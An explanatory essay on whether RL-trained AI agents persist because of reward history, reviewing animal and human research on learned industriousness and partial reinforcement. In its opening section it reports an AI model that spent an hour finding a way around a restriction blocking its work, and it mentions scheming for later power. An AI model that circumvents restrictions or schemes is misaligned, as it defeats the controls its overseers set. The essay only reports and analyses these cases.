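# Learned industriousness and intermittent reward as explanations of persistence in AI agents trained by reinforcement learning

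## What does it mean to explain an AI agent's persistence by its reward history?

Persistence means continuing to act towards an outcome after attempts have failed, whatever the cause. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running code, searching files and using other software, now show a good deal of it. Many of them have gone through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Some observers take their persistence as a sign that the agents have goals. Decades of laboratory work on rats and pigeons suggest that the agents may instead keep going because they were rewarded for it in training.

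Two cases show why the choice is hard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, designed to work alone for long periods, that ran into a restriction blocking part of its work. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction until it found one. The psychologist B. F. Skinner's *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957) describes a pigeon that had learned to peck a plastic disc for grain and had got used to making 900 pecks for each helping. After the experimenters disconnected the feeder, the bird pecked the disc 73,000 times in four and a half hours, or between four and five times a second.

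Few people would say the pigeon had a plan. Long runs of unrewarded pecks had always ended in a reward, so another long run was nothing new. The agent may likewise have persisted because training had rewarded persisting, or it may have persisted because it represented an outcome, wanted it (in some sense of "wanted") and chose actions to bring it about.

Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, argued that anyone who explains an animal's behaviour by its expectation of food then has to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard. Saying that an agent kept trying because it wanted to finish is open to the same objection. But a want is still worth positing if it predicts what the agent will do in new circumstances better than a list of past rewards does. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It,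 Everyone Dies*, calls dogged pursuit an important ingredient of hard achievements and expresses doubt that any mind could match humanity's large-scale output without some of it. If that is right, very capable agents will be tenacious, but it leaves open what their tenacity consists of.

The two answers can both be true, since a history of reward could have produced a goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens whichever computations inside a network led to high-scoring behaviour. One such computation might represent "get the tests to pass" and work out how, while another might amount to "after an error message, try a variation". Both would earn reward, so training would strengthen both. The rewards might therefore have built a unified goal, a trained disposition, or a mixture of the two. A unified goal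 is a single represented objective that selects and coordinates behaviour across situations. A trained disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way to certain cues that does not derive from such an objective. The distinction matters for arguments about scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training as a means to gaining power later. This is because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, motivations that produce the same behaviour in training can produce radically different behaviour once the system is in use.

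### Conditioning, extinction and schedules

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an action change how often it occurs. In Skinner's standard setup, a hungry pigeon stands in a box with a key on one wall. When it pecks the key, a tray of grain comes within reach for about four seconds. Even one presentation of grain immediately after a peck makes the pigeon peck more often. This strengthening of a response by what follows it is called reinforcement, and the grain is the reinforcer. Anything that makes a response more frequent by following it counts as a reinforcer, whether or not it involves pleasure or desire.

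If the experimenter disconnects the feeder, the rate of pecking falls back to its old level or lower. Psychologists use the word extinction for both the procedure of withholding reward and the decline that follows. The word is slightly misleading, because the behaviour has not disappeared permanently. According to the textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction*, almost all theorists now regard extinction as further learning. After a rest, the response returns for a while, and the animal relearns it faster than it first learned it. The original learning can also survive long disuse. Skinner set trained pigeons aside for four years and then lit up the pattern they had once pecked for food. One bird pecked it within two seconds and made about 700 unrewarded pecks over the next hour.

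Outside the laboratory, few actions are rewarded every time. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses are rewarded, and most of the classic experiments used one of a few simple schedules.

| Schedule | What earns the reward | Everyday example | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every response | A vending machine in working order | Regular responding that stops fairly soon once reward ends |
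| Fixed ratio | Every nth response | A bonus for every fifth sale | Fast work, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | A response after an unpredictable number of others | A slot machine | Very fast work with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | A cat visiting its bowl near its regular dinner time | Little at first, then more and more as the time approaches |
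| Variable interval | The first response after an unpredictable time | Checking a closing-down sale for the next price cut | A steady rate |

A fixed-ratio schedule of three rewards every third response. A variable-ratio schedule of three might reward four responses in twelve, such as the first, fifth, sixth and eighth. On both schedules, each response brings the next reward closer. An interval schedule rewards the first response after a period of time has passed, and extra responses earn nothing. A pigeon on a ten-minute interval needs to peck only once, after the ten minutes are up. An agent repairing a faulty program is closer to the ratio case, because waiting does not fix the program.

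Every schedule in the table except the continuous one is a form of intermittent reinforcement, also called partial reinforcement. One of the two theories that might explain persistent agents without a unified goal starts from intermittent reward.

### The two theories

Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after reward stops than behaviour that was rewarded every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. According to the main explanations, intermittent reward teaches an animal to continue through unrewarded stretches, either because those stretches resemble the conditions in which reward arrived before or because the animal has learned to respond despite frustration.

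Partial reinforcement usually slows extinction, but *Resistance to Extinction* also reports that it can speed extinction up when training has been short. After long training, it can slow extinction greatly. Skinner put pigeons on an irregular schedule whose longest gap between rewards was over 21 minutes. When the rewards stopped, one bird made more than 6,000 further pecks with little change of pace.

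The other theory is learned industriousness, which Eisenberger proposed in *Learned Industriousness* (1992). When high effort is repeatedly rewarded, according to this theory, the sensation of effort takes on some reward value of its own (secondary reward value) and so becomes less unpleasant. Since different tasks produce similar sensations of effort, the animal or person will then work harder on other tasks too.

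Eisenberger accepted the standard accounts of partial reinforcement but thought they were too narrow. They explain why one kind of response, such as pressing a particular lever, is slow to stop, but explain much less about why one student studies harder than a classmate across many courses. To explain that, he needed something that different tasks share, and he chose the feeling of exertion. This makes his theory broad but also hard to apply to a language model, which has no obvious counterpart to effort that initially feels bad. The partial reinforcement effect requires only a history of unrewarded responses with rewards scattered among them.

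### How outcome rewards train a language model

A language model is a network whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. It first learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights according to how well the model does at tasks.

Suppose a model has to repair a program. It reads a file, makes a change, runs the program, gets an error message, makes another change, and so on until it stops. Each step is an action followed by an observation, and the whole sequence is one attempt. A checker scores the attempt only after it ends. In the general framework of *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the score is 1 or 0, depending, for example, on whether the finished code passes a set of tests. This is a sparse outcome reward, meaning that the model gets one signal at the end and nothing for the steps along the way. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon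 Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, describe it as the typical way of training language models by reinforcement. They also point out that an attempt that gets through dozens of subproblems and fails at the last one scores zero, the same as an attempt that made no progress.

In a common version of the method, the training program has the model attempt the same task several times and calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of minus 0.25 (before any rescaling). The program then changes the weights to make the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

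Training credits every step in an attempt with the attempt's outcome. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) treats this as a defect because the signal cannot distinguish useful steps from redundant or mistaken ones. If a successful attempt included six failed repairs before a seventh that worked, training strengthens all seven, along with the habit of continuing after a failure. Long attempts that fail have the opposite effect, weakening that habit along with every step they contain, including the useful ones.

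The method also needs some successes. If the model never produces a correct answer, it gets no learning signal, a problem that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls an exploration bottleneck. Researchers have tried to get around this by also rewarding partial progress, which makes the reward less sparse.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is a number that another program uses to change the model's weights. The model need not register this number in any way, whereas a pigeon in a conditioning experiment eats the grain it gets as a reward.

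A second difference, more important here, is that a model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent that works out a difficult request today therefore starts from zero when the same request comes in tomorrow. The weights stayed fixed throughout their tests on simulated banking customers, and an ordinary agent did no better on later tries at a task than on its first. Adding an external store of written lessons, a kind of product their company makes, raised the success rate to 1.6 times the baseline, even when the only feedback was whether the task had succeeded.

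A pigeon pecking a key that no longer delivers food learns from each unrewarded peck. An AI agent usually doesn't learn this way during a task, because its model's weights stay fixed. The record of the task so far does change, and the model takes it as input before each new step. If the agent eventually gives up, it does so because the same weights respond differently to a longer list of failures. Some models are updated during use, however. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) surveys research methods for doing this, and Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes training a coding model on feedback from its users.

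### Three senses of persistence

The word "persistence" covers at least three things, and the theories of learned industriousness and intermittent reward do not apply equally to all of them. Researchers sometimes treat persistence as a single ability, which is reasonable for forecasting what agents will be able to do but too coarse for explaining their behaviour. For example, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* hypothesises that persistence, along with dexterity and adaptability, underlies good performance on long tasks, and tries to measure such abilities with small artificial tests.

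An agent may retry within one task, as OpenAI's model did for an hour. The weights are normally fixed during such an episode, so this is not extinction in the strict sense. It is more like a pigeon being 600 pecks into a run of 900 while the feeder is still connected. The partial reinforcement theories can be extended to cover this case. If training contained many attempts in which failure came before success, signs of recent failure could have become a cue for trying again. It is hard to judge whether this happened with OpenAI's model, because OpenAI does not report which behaviour had been rewarded.

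An agent's behaviour may also resist later training. Suppose a developer decides that a model retries too much, changes the scoring so that retrying is no longer rewarded, and resumes training. One can then count how many weight updates it takes for the behaviour to fade. This is the nearest counterpart to extinction in an animal, and the partial reinforcement effect implies that retrying should take longer to remove if it was rewarded only occasionally than if it was rewarded every time. The match is imperfect because an experimenter extinguishes a pigeon's pecking by giving it no reward, whereas a training method that learns from differences between attempts would learn nothing if every attempt scored zero.

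Finally, an agent may work hard on kinds of task that its training did not include. Partial reinforcement theories explain little of this unless the new task presents the old cues. Learned industriousness is the more natural explanation because it predicts transfer, meaning that training on one task affects behavior on a different one. For example, it predicts that a model rewarded on long, difficult mathematics problems would search longer through legal documents than a similar model trained on easy problems. A general goal of finishing whatever it starts could produce the same result. A model that retried failing code for an hour but gave up early on everything else would be evidence against both explanations.

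## Does being rewarded for effort make animals and people work harder at other tasks?

The transfer that learned industriousness predicts is surprising because animals generally economise on effort. Clark Hull gave the standard statement of this tendency in 1943 as the law of least effort. When two actions have brought the same reward equally often, an animal gradually comes to choose the less laborious one. Rats pick the shorter of two runways and the lighter of two levers, and when a lever needs a certain force, they drift towards pressing no harder than they need to.

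People also tend to avoid mental effort. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments by Kool and colleagues in which participants preferred the option that took less thought, even when the options took equally long and were equally likely to produce errors. In a later experiment, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort. Kukkonen (2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by David and colleagues for the broader finding that people experience mental effort as unpleasant.

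The law applies only when the rewards are equal. Eisenberger thought this was rare outside the laboratory, because harder work usually brings a larger or better reward. The law does not cover how much extra work a better reward is worth. Other models of behaviour do cover that trade-off, but in them the unpleasantness of effort is fixed, whereas Eisenberger proposed that experience changes it.

### From rewarded effort to general industriousness

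The theory treats effort as something an animal feels. A rat can work harder by pressing a lever more often, more forcefully, for longer or more precisely, and a student by solving more problems, solving them faster or more accurately, or taking on more complex ones. Eisenberger assumed that all of these produce similar, though not identical, sensations. He granted that the likeness between physical and mental effort might be partly metaphorical, but noted that muscular fatigue makes people worse at mental arithmetic and short-term memory tasks.

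The sensation of effort gains secondary reward value by ordinary conditioning, as a bell does when food repeatedly follows it. Conversely, rewarding easy work makes low effort more attractive and gradually reduces any reward value that high effort had gained.

If the effort of running feels like the effort of pressing a lever, a rat that has earned food by running hard should find lever pressing less unpleasant, even if it has never touched a lever. It should press harder when pressing harder is rewarded, and keep pressing longer after the food stops.

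Eisenberger put this in words, but an inequality makes the prediction easier to see. An animal choosing between a hard option and an easy one takes the hard one when

R(hard) − R(easy) > C(hard) − C(easy),

where R is the value of the reward and C is the unpleasantness of the work. Suppose the hard option pays two pellets and the easy one pays one, and the extra work is as bad as losing 1.2 pellets. The rat takes the easy option. If training lowers the extra unpleasantness to 0.8 pellets, the rat switches. If both options pay one pellet, it still takes the easy one, before and after training. Eisenberger therefore kept the law of least effort and added that the price of effort depends on the animal's history. His theory makes animals more willing to work for a better reward, which is a weaker claim than saying that they come to want hard work for its own sake.

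### What widens transfer and what narrows it

Eisenberger expected the reward value of effort to be tied partly to the setting where the effort had been rewarded, so transfer should be greater between similar situations. He and his colleagues tested several predictions of this idea, mostly on students and schoolchildren.

Training on varied tasks should make effort transfer more widely, because it links effort to more kinds of situations. In one experiment, female college students practised anagrams, mathematics problems, perceptual problems or a mixture of all three, and then wrote a short essay. Every group did the same total number of practice trials. The students who had practised the mixture wrote the longest essays and the best ones for their length.

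What people tell themselves about effort can also widen transfer. Eisenberger (1990) paid children for remembering pictures and taught some of them to explain each success to themselves. One group learned to say that they did well at remembering pictures when they tried hard, and another that they did well in all their school work when they tried hard. The children then chose between a lot of tedious copying for a large reward and a little copying for a small one. Those who had learned the statement about all their school work chose the larger job more often than the others.

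Discrimination training narrows transfer. It rewards high effort in the presence of one signal and low effort in the presence of another, so the signals come to control how hard the learner works. In the experiment that tested this, two people took turns giving students pairs of cartoons to compare. One always asked for five differences per pair and the other for only one. The students later wrote longer and better essays when the person who had asked for five differences assigned the essay than when the other person did.

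Transfer is also strongest within the same kind of effort. Children with learning disabilities who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading fast wrote their stories faster. So even on Eisenberger's own evidence, rewarding effort makes learners more willing to exert that kind of effort in similar settings, rather than making them work harder at everything.

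Eisenberger used these findings to argue against relying on theories of intermittent reward. Those theories concern how often a response goes unrewarded, so they apply to a rat that has to press a lever 15 times for each pellet, but not obviously to one that has to make a single hard press. One broader version holds that animals which learn to carry on through frustration will also carry on through other disruptions. If so, getting used to long waits for food should make an animal readier to work. But Eisenberger reported that rats that had waited a long time between free helpings were no more likely afterwards to choose a heavy lever with a large reward. Similarly, practice at waiting made children more willing to wait, and practice at hard tasks made them more willing to work, but neither had a measurable effect on the other.

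### Transfer between tasks in rats

Wenrich and colleagues (1967) gave one group of rats food after every trip down a runway and another group food after every 15th trip. All the rats then learned to press a lever that delivered food every time. When the lever stopped delivering food, the rats that had made 15 trips per meal kept pressing it more than the others did. McCuller, Wong and Amsel (1976) ran the tasks in the opposite order. Their rats pressed a lever either once or 15 times for each helping of food and later learned to run down an alley for food. After the food in the alley stopped, the rats that had pressed 15 times for food ran faster. The difference remained after the experimenters restored the food and withdrew it again.

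Both results show transfer between quite different movements, but they do not show that effort caused it. A rat that makes 15 trips per meal works harder and also gets used to going unrewarded. To separate these two effects, Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro (1979) varied how hard rats had to press a lever.

Rats with a stiff lever often press too weakly, and those failed presses are also unrewarded responses. The experimenters therefore paired each rat that had a stiff lever with a yoked control that had a light one. Whenever the first rat pressed too weakly, its partner had to make one more press. Both rats then made about the same number of presses per reward, but the rat with the stiff lever had to press harder. When the experimenters later stopped rewarding runway trips, the rats trained on the stiff lever made trips at a substantially higher rate than the controls. This is probably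 the cleanest evidence for the theory in animals, since the number of unrewarded presses cannot explain it.

Eisenberger and others (1989) later tested directly whether rewarding effort makes rats choose harder work for more food. Rats could press a heavy lever for two pellets or a light one for one pellet. They then spent time in a runway, where some got food after every round trip and others after every fifth. Yoked controls got food in the runway at the same intervals regardless of what they did. Back at the levers, the rats that had made five trips per reward chose the heavy lever more often than before throughout the 12 test sessions. The other groups' choices did not change.

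The amount of training also matters. Laboratory rats usually eat either from the cage floor or from a hopper, where they have to gnaw pellets through wire mesh. Hopper-fed rats persisted longer than floor-fed rats in an unrewarded runway in another room after 27 days of feeding, but not after nine days.

### Early experiments on people

Eisenberger and Leonard (1980) gave college students either complex or simple anagrams, while a control group read the solution words. Each student in a yoked group was paired with a student in the complex-anagram group, and got an easy anagram whenever that partner had solved a complex one and an unsolvable anagram whenever the partner had failed. The yoked students therefore had the same sequence of successes and failures as their partners, but none of their successes took hard thinking. All the students then tried unsolvable perceptual problems. Those who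 had worked on complex anagrams persisted longer than the comparison groups.

The yoked design rules out the idea that a mixture of success and failure is enough by itself. But the yoked students succeeded only when the task was easy and failed whenever it was hard, so they may have learned that effort is useless. A gap between them and their partners could come partly from the yoked students giving up sooner.

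In one experiment outside the laboratory, children with learning disabilities earned tokens for learning words, either one for every correct word or one for every four or five. On a later mathematics test, the children who had needed four or five words per token spent much more of the time working and solved many more problems. The teacher's aide who rated their work did not know which group each child belonged to. In another experiment, students who had done difficult mathematics and perceptual problems cheated less on a nearly impossible anagram test than students who had done easier ones. Eisenberger took this to mean that a dishonest shortcut is less tempting when effort is less unpleasant.

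Much of this evidence comes from Eisenberger's own laboratory, through a review he wrote in support of his theory. The review gives the direction of many effects but not their size. Independent evidence comes from Wenrich's and McCuller's experiments and from Boyagian and Nation (1981), who found that students rewarded for pressing a pad hard later solved anagrams faster than students who had pressed it gently.

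### Larger tests with payment for mental effort

*Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (Clay, Mlynski and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest modern test. The researchers tested whether people rewarded for effort would later choose harder tasks when no further reward was on offer. In the laboratory, 121 people did the N-back, a memory task in which they watched a series of letters and responded when the current letter matched the one shown one, two or three steps earlier. They received between 1 and 60 cents after each of 15 blocks. In the experimental group, payments rose with effort, which the researchers estimated from how quickly the heart began to eject blood after each electrical signal to beat. The control group received random payments. Everyone then did 50 addition problems and chose the difficulty level, from 1 to 5, knowing that they would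 receive neither money nor feedback.

The experimental group chose an average difficulty level of 3.10 and the control group 2.87, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for how good at mathematics people thought they were (p = 0.029), but narrowly missed significance without that adjustment (p = 0.055). The experimental group was as accurate as the control group at each level and showed as much effort on the heart measure, so its members were not choosing harder problems and then trying less.

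The payment scheme tracked effort less closely than this summary suggests. In the experimental group, a one-step block paid 1 to 5 cents, a two-step block 10 to 15 cents and a three-step block 40 to 60 cents. Unless someone stopped trying altogether, the heart measure only changed the payment within these ranges. Most of the variation in payment therefore came from the difficulty of the block, not from how hard the person worked.

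Five online experiments with 1,457 people did not use the heart measure and based payment only on difficulty. The effect size d in the table is the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Online experiment | Participants | d | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.49 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | −0.21 to 0.29 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.03 to 0.54 | 0.026 |
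| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | −0.04 to 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.11 to 0.46 | 0.001 |
| All five pooled | 1,457 | 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.33 | below 0.0001 |

Only two of the five studies were statistically significant on their own, but all five estimates are positive and statistically consistent with one another. The researchers pooled every study they had run with this design and had preregistered the last four, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the result. The effect is small, but the training lasted only about 12 minutes. With d at 0.22, a randomly chosen member of the experimental group would pick harder problems than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 56 per cent of the time.

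Lin and colleagues (2024) also rewarded adults for effort and then looked at which tasks they chose, but their results are weaker. Brooker and Lo Iacono (2025), in *A Comment on "An Experimental Manipulation of the Value of Effort"*, summarise the findings as limited evidence that people kept choosing harder tasks once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that they did so on a separate, unrewarded task. They reanalysed the original data and got the same main results under different statistical assumptions, which makes a calculation error unlikely, but they did not test new participants.

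A person might choose harder tasks without enjoying them. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of enjoyment in 194 people. Their payment scheme was more precise than Clay's, adding a cent for every 0.2 milliseconds the heart interval shortened. Each control participant got the same amounts as someone in the experimental group, but in shuffled order. Everyone then did easy and hard addition problems without pay while electrodes recorded the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

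The experimental group showed more activity in the smiling muscle after finishing a problem, mainly a hard one, but not while waiting for a problem or working on it. The groups did not differ in frowning-muscle activity at any stage, or in how much they said they wanted to do the problems or liked doing them. This single difference is modest evidence of pleasure. The researchers suggest that its timing reflects the training, in which the money always arrived after the effort. If so, the training made it more rewarding to have worked hard, but hardly changed how rewarding the work itself was.

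Kraus's participants could not choose their level of difficulty, so the experiment does not show whether tying payment closely to effort would change what people choose. The heart measure also showed no difference in how hard the two groups worked on the addition problems. In *Breaking Procrastination Down*, people who divided a task into parts and rewarded themselves reported enjoying the effort more than a control group did (5.39 against 4.67 on the rating scale), but the ratings were for the task they had just done, not a new one.

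Clay's team also argues that people often avoid effort, even though reward can make it attractive, because everyday rewards usually depend on success. Hard tasks take more effort and fail more often, so a person paid only for success may learn to expect failure when a task takes effort, which would make effort more unpleasant. In the team's own experiments, participants needed only 50 per cent accuracy to be paid, and nearly all of them reached it on nearly every block. Whether rewarding only success makes effort more or less attractive therefore depends on how often hard attempts succeed.

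### Could beliefs explain the effect?

Participants sometimes do what they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call experimenter demand. It cannot explain the results with rats, but it is a reasonable worry in Clay's experiments with people, who could see that the harder blocks paid more. Clay and colleagues told their laboratory participants that nobody could see their screens, and excluded seven who believed the experimenter could watch their performance on the addition problems. These steps reduce the motive to impress someone, but a participant could still have picked hard problems out of a general wish to be helpful.

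A learned belief that effort brings reward is harder to rule out. The psychologist Howard Rachlin suggested to Eisenberger that an animal that has to respond many times for each reward might learn a general rule that rewards take sustained activity. Eisenberger accepted that this might happen alongside conditioning but gave two reasons for thinking it was not the full explanation. The rats with stiff levers did not need more presses or more time than their partners, so they had no reason to learn such a rule. And the rats choosing between heavy and light levers had already tried both many times and knew what reward each one gave, so a new belief about rewards should not have changed their choice, whereas finding effort less unpleasant would.

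A related proposal, from Albert Bandura's theory of self-efficacy, is that success at hard tasks makes people more confident that they can do other hard tasks. Eisenberger replied that some of his tests required no particular ability. Every child in the copying experiments had already shown that they could copy nonsense words, and the training changed how often they agreed to do it.

The evidence from people does not separate beliefs from conditioning very well. The children who told themselves that trying hard helped in all their school work had learned a belief about effort, and that belief changed how far their training transferred. Clay's participants knew they would get no more money, but they could still have expected hard problems to be more interesting or to give them useful practice.

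A recent challenge to the law of least effort makes the belief explanation more attractive. Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* describes a 2026 paper in which Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and others argue that effort is neutral in itself, like spending money, and that people avoid it only when it seems wasted. They note that infants show no spontaneous dislike of effort and that children of about six smile more after succeeding at something difficult than at something easy. If they are right, effort is not very unpleasant to begin with, so rewarding it may instead change people's beliefs about whether hard work is worthwhile. But their evidence that people choose the easier path only when rewards are equal does not contradict Hull's law, which was always limited to that case.

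### The pigeon "work ethic" effect

Some experiments that appear to test learned industriousness instead test whether an animal values a reward more when it has worked harder for it. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) separates effects on the value of effort itself from effects on the value of what effort produces. Learned industriousness is an effect of the first kind. The second kind includes people's greater liking for furniture they have assembled themselves and the "work ethic" effect in pigeons.

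Clement, Feltus, Kaiser and Zentall (2000) reported that pigeons seemed to prefer a food signal that had taken many pecks to obtain over one that had taken a single peck. The usual explanation, called contrast, is that work puts the animal in an unpleasant state, so whatever comes next is a greater improvement and seems better.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried six times to reproduce this effect and failed. Their 2007 abstract, reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *Failure to replicate the "work ethic" effect in pigeons*, describes birds that had to peck either once or many times (20 or 40) to reach a pair of signals, one of which led to food. Given a choice between the food signals from the low-effort and high-effort trials, the pigeons were mostly indifferent on average. The extra work did seem to bother them, because they took much longer to start pecking on high-effort trials. Behaviorist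 Book Club also reports that a follow-up that gave the birds extensive training found no preference.

Inzlicht and colleagues cite positive results from rats, starlings and even locusts, so the idea that effort adds value to outcomes does not depend only on pigeon studies. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025) note that in studies of human choice, the relation between effort and the value of an outcome takes several shapes. But none of these findings, including the failures with pigeons, is direct evidence for or against Eisenberger's theory, because a pigeon could be indifferent between two food signals and still have become more willing to peck.

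The contrast explanation is even in tension with his theory, because it assumes that effort stays unpleasant. If training makes effort less unpleasant, the relief afterwards should shrink. Contrast could still explain part of what Kraus and colleagues saw, since people may smile with relief when a hard problem is over. The researchers argued against this because, in the experimental group, more smiling after hard problems went with higher ratings of enjoyment. This correlation supports their view, but the analysis was exploratory, and someone who enjoyed solving a problem could also be glad that it was over.

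### When training does not transfer

In *Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?* (2018), Rick, Donaire and colleagues trained rats to run down a runway, giving some rats food on every trial and others on half the trials. The rats then went into a chamber with a running wheel, where a pellet arrived every minute regardless of what they did. Those that had received food on half the trials ran slightly more in the wheel, but the overall difference was not significant. A second experiment reversed the order. Rats that had received spaced-out pellets while they had a wheel did not persist longer in an unrewarded runway than rats that had received all their pellets at once.

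This is weak evidence against learned industriousness. Each group had only eight rats, and rewarding half the trips meant about two trips per meal, compared with 15 in Wenrich's experiment. The rats also earned nothing for using the wheel, whereas Eisenberger's theory concerns work that leads to reward. The researchers were testing a different idea, that animals learn to keep going despite frustration and carry this over to other frustrating situations.

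They also recount an older result that is harder for Eisenberger's theory to explain. Ross (1964) trained rats to run or climb for food, rewarding some of them intermittently, and later tested how long they would keep running for water after it stopped coming. Intermittent reward made the rats trained to run persist longer, but made those trained to climb give up sooner. Climbing is hard work, so if rewarded effort had become less unpleasant, the climbers should have persisted longer too. The result makes more sense if the rats had learned to respond to frustration with a particular movement, which helped when the new task required the same movement and interfered otherwise.

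## Why does intermittent reward make a behaviour slow to disappear?

Ross's climbing rats are easier to understand if intermittent reward teaches an animal what to do when it is frustrated. Abram Amsel developed that idea to explain the partial reinforcement extinction effect, which psychologists had known about since the late 1930s. There are still several theories of the effect, and they differ on what an animal must learn in training for its behaviour to last.

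In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys trained students to blink at a light by following the light with a puff of air to the eye. (The puff is hardly a reward, but it keeps the learned response going as a reward would.) One group received the puff on all of 96 trials, a second on a random half of 96 trials, and a third on all of 48 trials. After the puffs stopped, the students who had received them half the time kept blinking at the light longest, although the first group had experienced twice as many pairings of light and puff.

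Hilton (1967) says Humphreys's experiments played an important part in starting this research, but most later studies used animals that had to do something for food, such as run down an alley. The effect was easy to reproduce in these studies. It was much harder to show in animals that received food after a signal regardless of what they did, and *Resistance to Extinction* still describes that evidence as contradictory.

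### Why the effect embarrassed older theories

Humphreys found that intermittent reward made a habit last longer, but most theories of the time predicted the opposite. They held that each reward strengthens a habit, so more rewards should make it last longer. If each missing reward also weakens the habit, intermittent reward should make it disappear even sooner. Let V be the strength of a habit, between 0 and 1. Suppose each reward closes a tenth of the gap between V and 1, and each unrewarded trial removes a tenth of V. V ends up close to 1 for an animal that always gets food, and around 0.5 for one that gets food on half its trials. If both animals quit once V drops below 0.1, the one that always got food needs 22 unrewarded trials to quit and the other needs only 16.

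*Extinction from a rationalist perspective* (Gallistel, 2012) describes two further problems with these theories. If unrewarded trials undo the effect of rewarded ones, an animal trained on a mix of the two should need more rewards before it starts to respond. Several laboratories have found that it needs about the same number. The theories also imply that responding should fade during every long gap between rewards. With the numbers above, 50 unrewarded pecks would cut V to about half a per cent of its starting value, but pigeons on variable-ratio schedules peck steadily through such gaps.

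A theory has to explain why the same missing reward affects animals differently depending on their reward history. It is not enough to assume that unrewarded trials reduce habit strength only slightly. A habit would then survive the gaps in intermittent reward, but habits trained with continuous reward would also take much longer to disappear than they actually do.

### Frustration as a cue to continue

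Amsel attributed the difference to expectation, arguing that a missing reward frustrates only an animal that expected one. In his experiment with Roussel, rats ran down an alley to a box that sometimes held food and then on to another box that always did. They ran faster to the second box when the first had been empty, which Amsel took as a sign that frustration had energised them. Daly later found that rats would learn a new response just to get away from a place where food had stopped appearing, which suggests that they also try to escape frustration.

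Amsel (1994), in *Precis of Frustration Theory*, sets out four stages by which intermittent reward turns frustration into a reason to continue:

1. The early rewards teach the rat to expect food in the alley.
2. Once the rat expects food, an empty box frustrates it. After enough empty boxes, the sight of the alley brings on a learned, anticipatory form of frustration before the rat reaches the end.
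3. This anticipation prompts other responses that compete with running, so the rat runs more slowly and less consistently.
4. The rat keeps running often enough to find food while it is anticipating frustration. Food therefore rewards running in that state, and the anticipation of frustration becomes a cue for running.

When the food stops for good, a rat that used to find it on only some runs feels frustration, a state in which running has often led to food. Frustration is new to a rat that found food every time, and whatever it does instead of running brings some relief.

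The theory also predicts that the effect of reward size depends on whether reward was continuous or intermittent. Losing a large reward should be more frustrating than losing a small one, so larger rewards should make a rat give up sooner after continuous reward. After intermittent reward, they should make it persist longer, because it has learned to run despite stronger frustration. *Resistance to Extinction* credits Roberts with confirming both predictions, and counts this among the theory's best successes. A theory of habit strength would have trouble explaining why larger rewards make continuously rewarded rats give up sooner, since larger rewards ought to build stronger habits.

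Amsel did not think every rat would reach the fourth stage. A rat might remain in the conflict of the third stage, or it might learn to avoid the alley, in which case intermittent reward would make it give up sooner. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, unless one can predict which rats will reach the fourth stage.

### The memory of unrewarded trials

E. J. Capaldi proposed an explanation that requires an animal to remember only what happened on the last few trials. If it gets food while it remembers a run of failures, that memory becomes a cue for responding. Extinction is a long run of failures, so the cue remains and the animal keeps responding.

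Capaldi and Waters tested this with rats that had too little training to develop much frustration. One group found food on all of its first five runs, another on all of its first ten, and a third made five runs without food and then five with it. When food stopped, the third group persisted longer than the first. Amsel's theory predicts that these two groups would behave alike, because the third group had no reason to expect food during its first five runs and so should not have been frustrated by the empty box. Godbout, Ziff and Capaldi also found the partial reinforcement effect after only two to five rewards, fewer than the eight or so that Hug estimated rats need before a missing reward visibly changes their behaviour.

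The theory implies that the order of rewards matters as well as the proportion of runs rewarded. In the table, two rats each make six runs a day and find food on three of them. Suppose that each rat forgets the previous day's runs overnight.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food early:** outcome | food | food | food | none | none | none |
| What the rat remembers at the start | nothing | food | food | food | one failure | two failures |
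| **Food late:** outcome | none | none | none | food | food | food |
| What the rat remembers at the start | nothing | one failure | two failures | three failures | food | food |

The rat that gets its food early never finds food while remembering a failure, because each failure is followed by another failure or by the end of the day. The rat that gets its food late finds some on its fourth run, while remembering three failures. Both rats get food on half their runs, but only the second learns that food can follow failure, so it should keep running for longer once the food stops.

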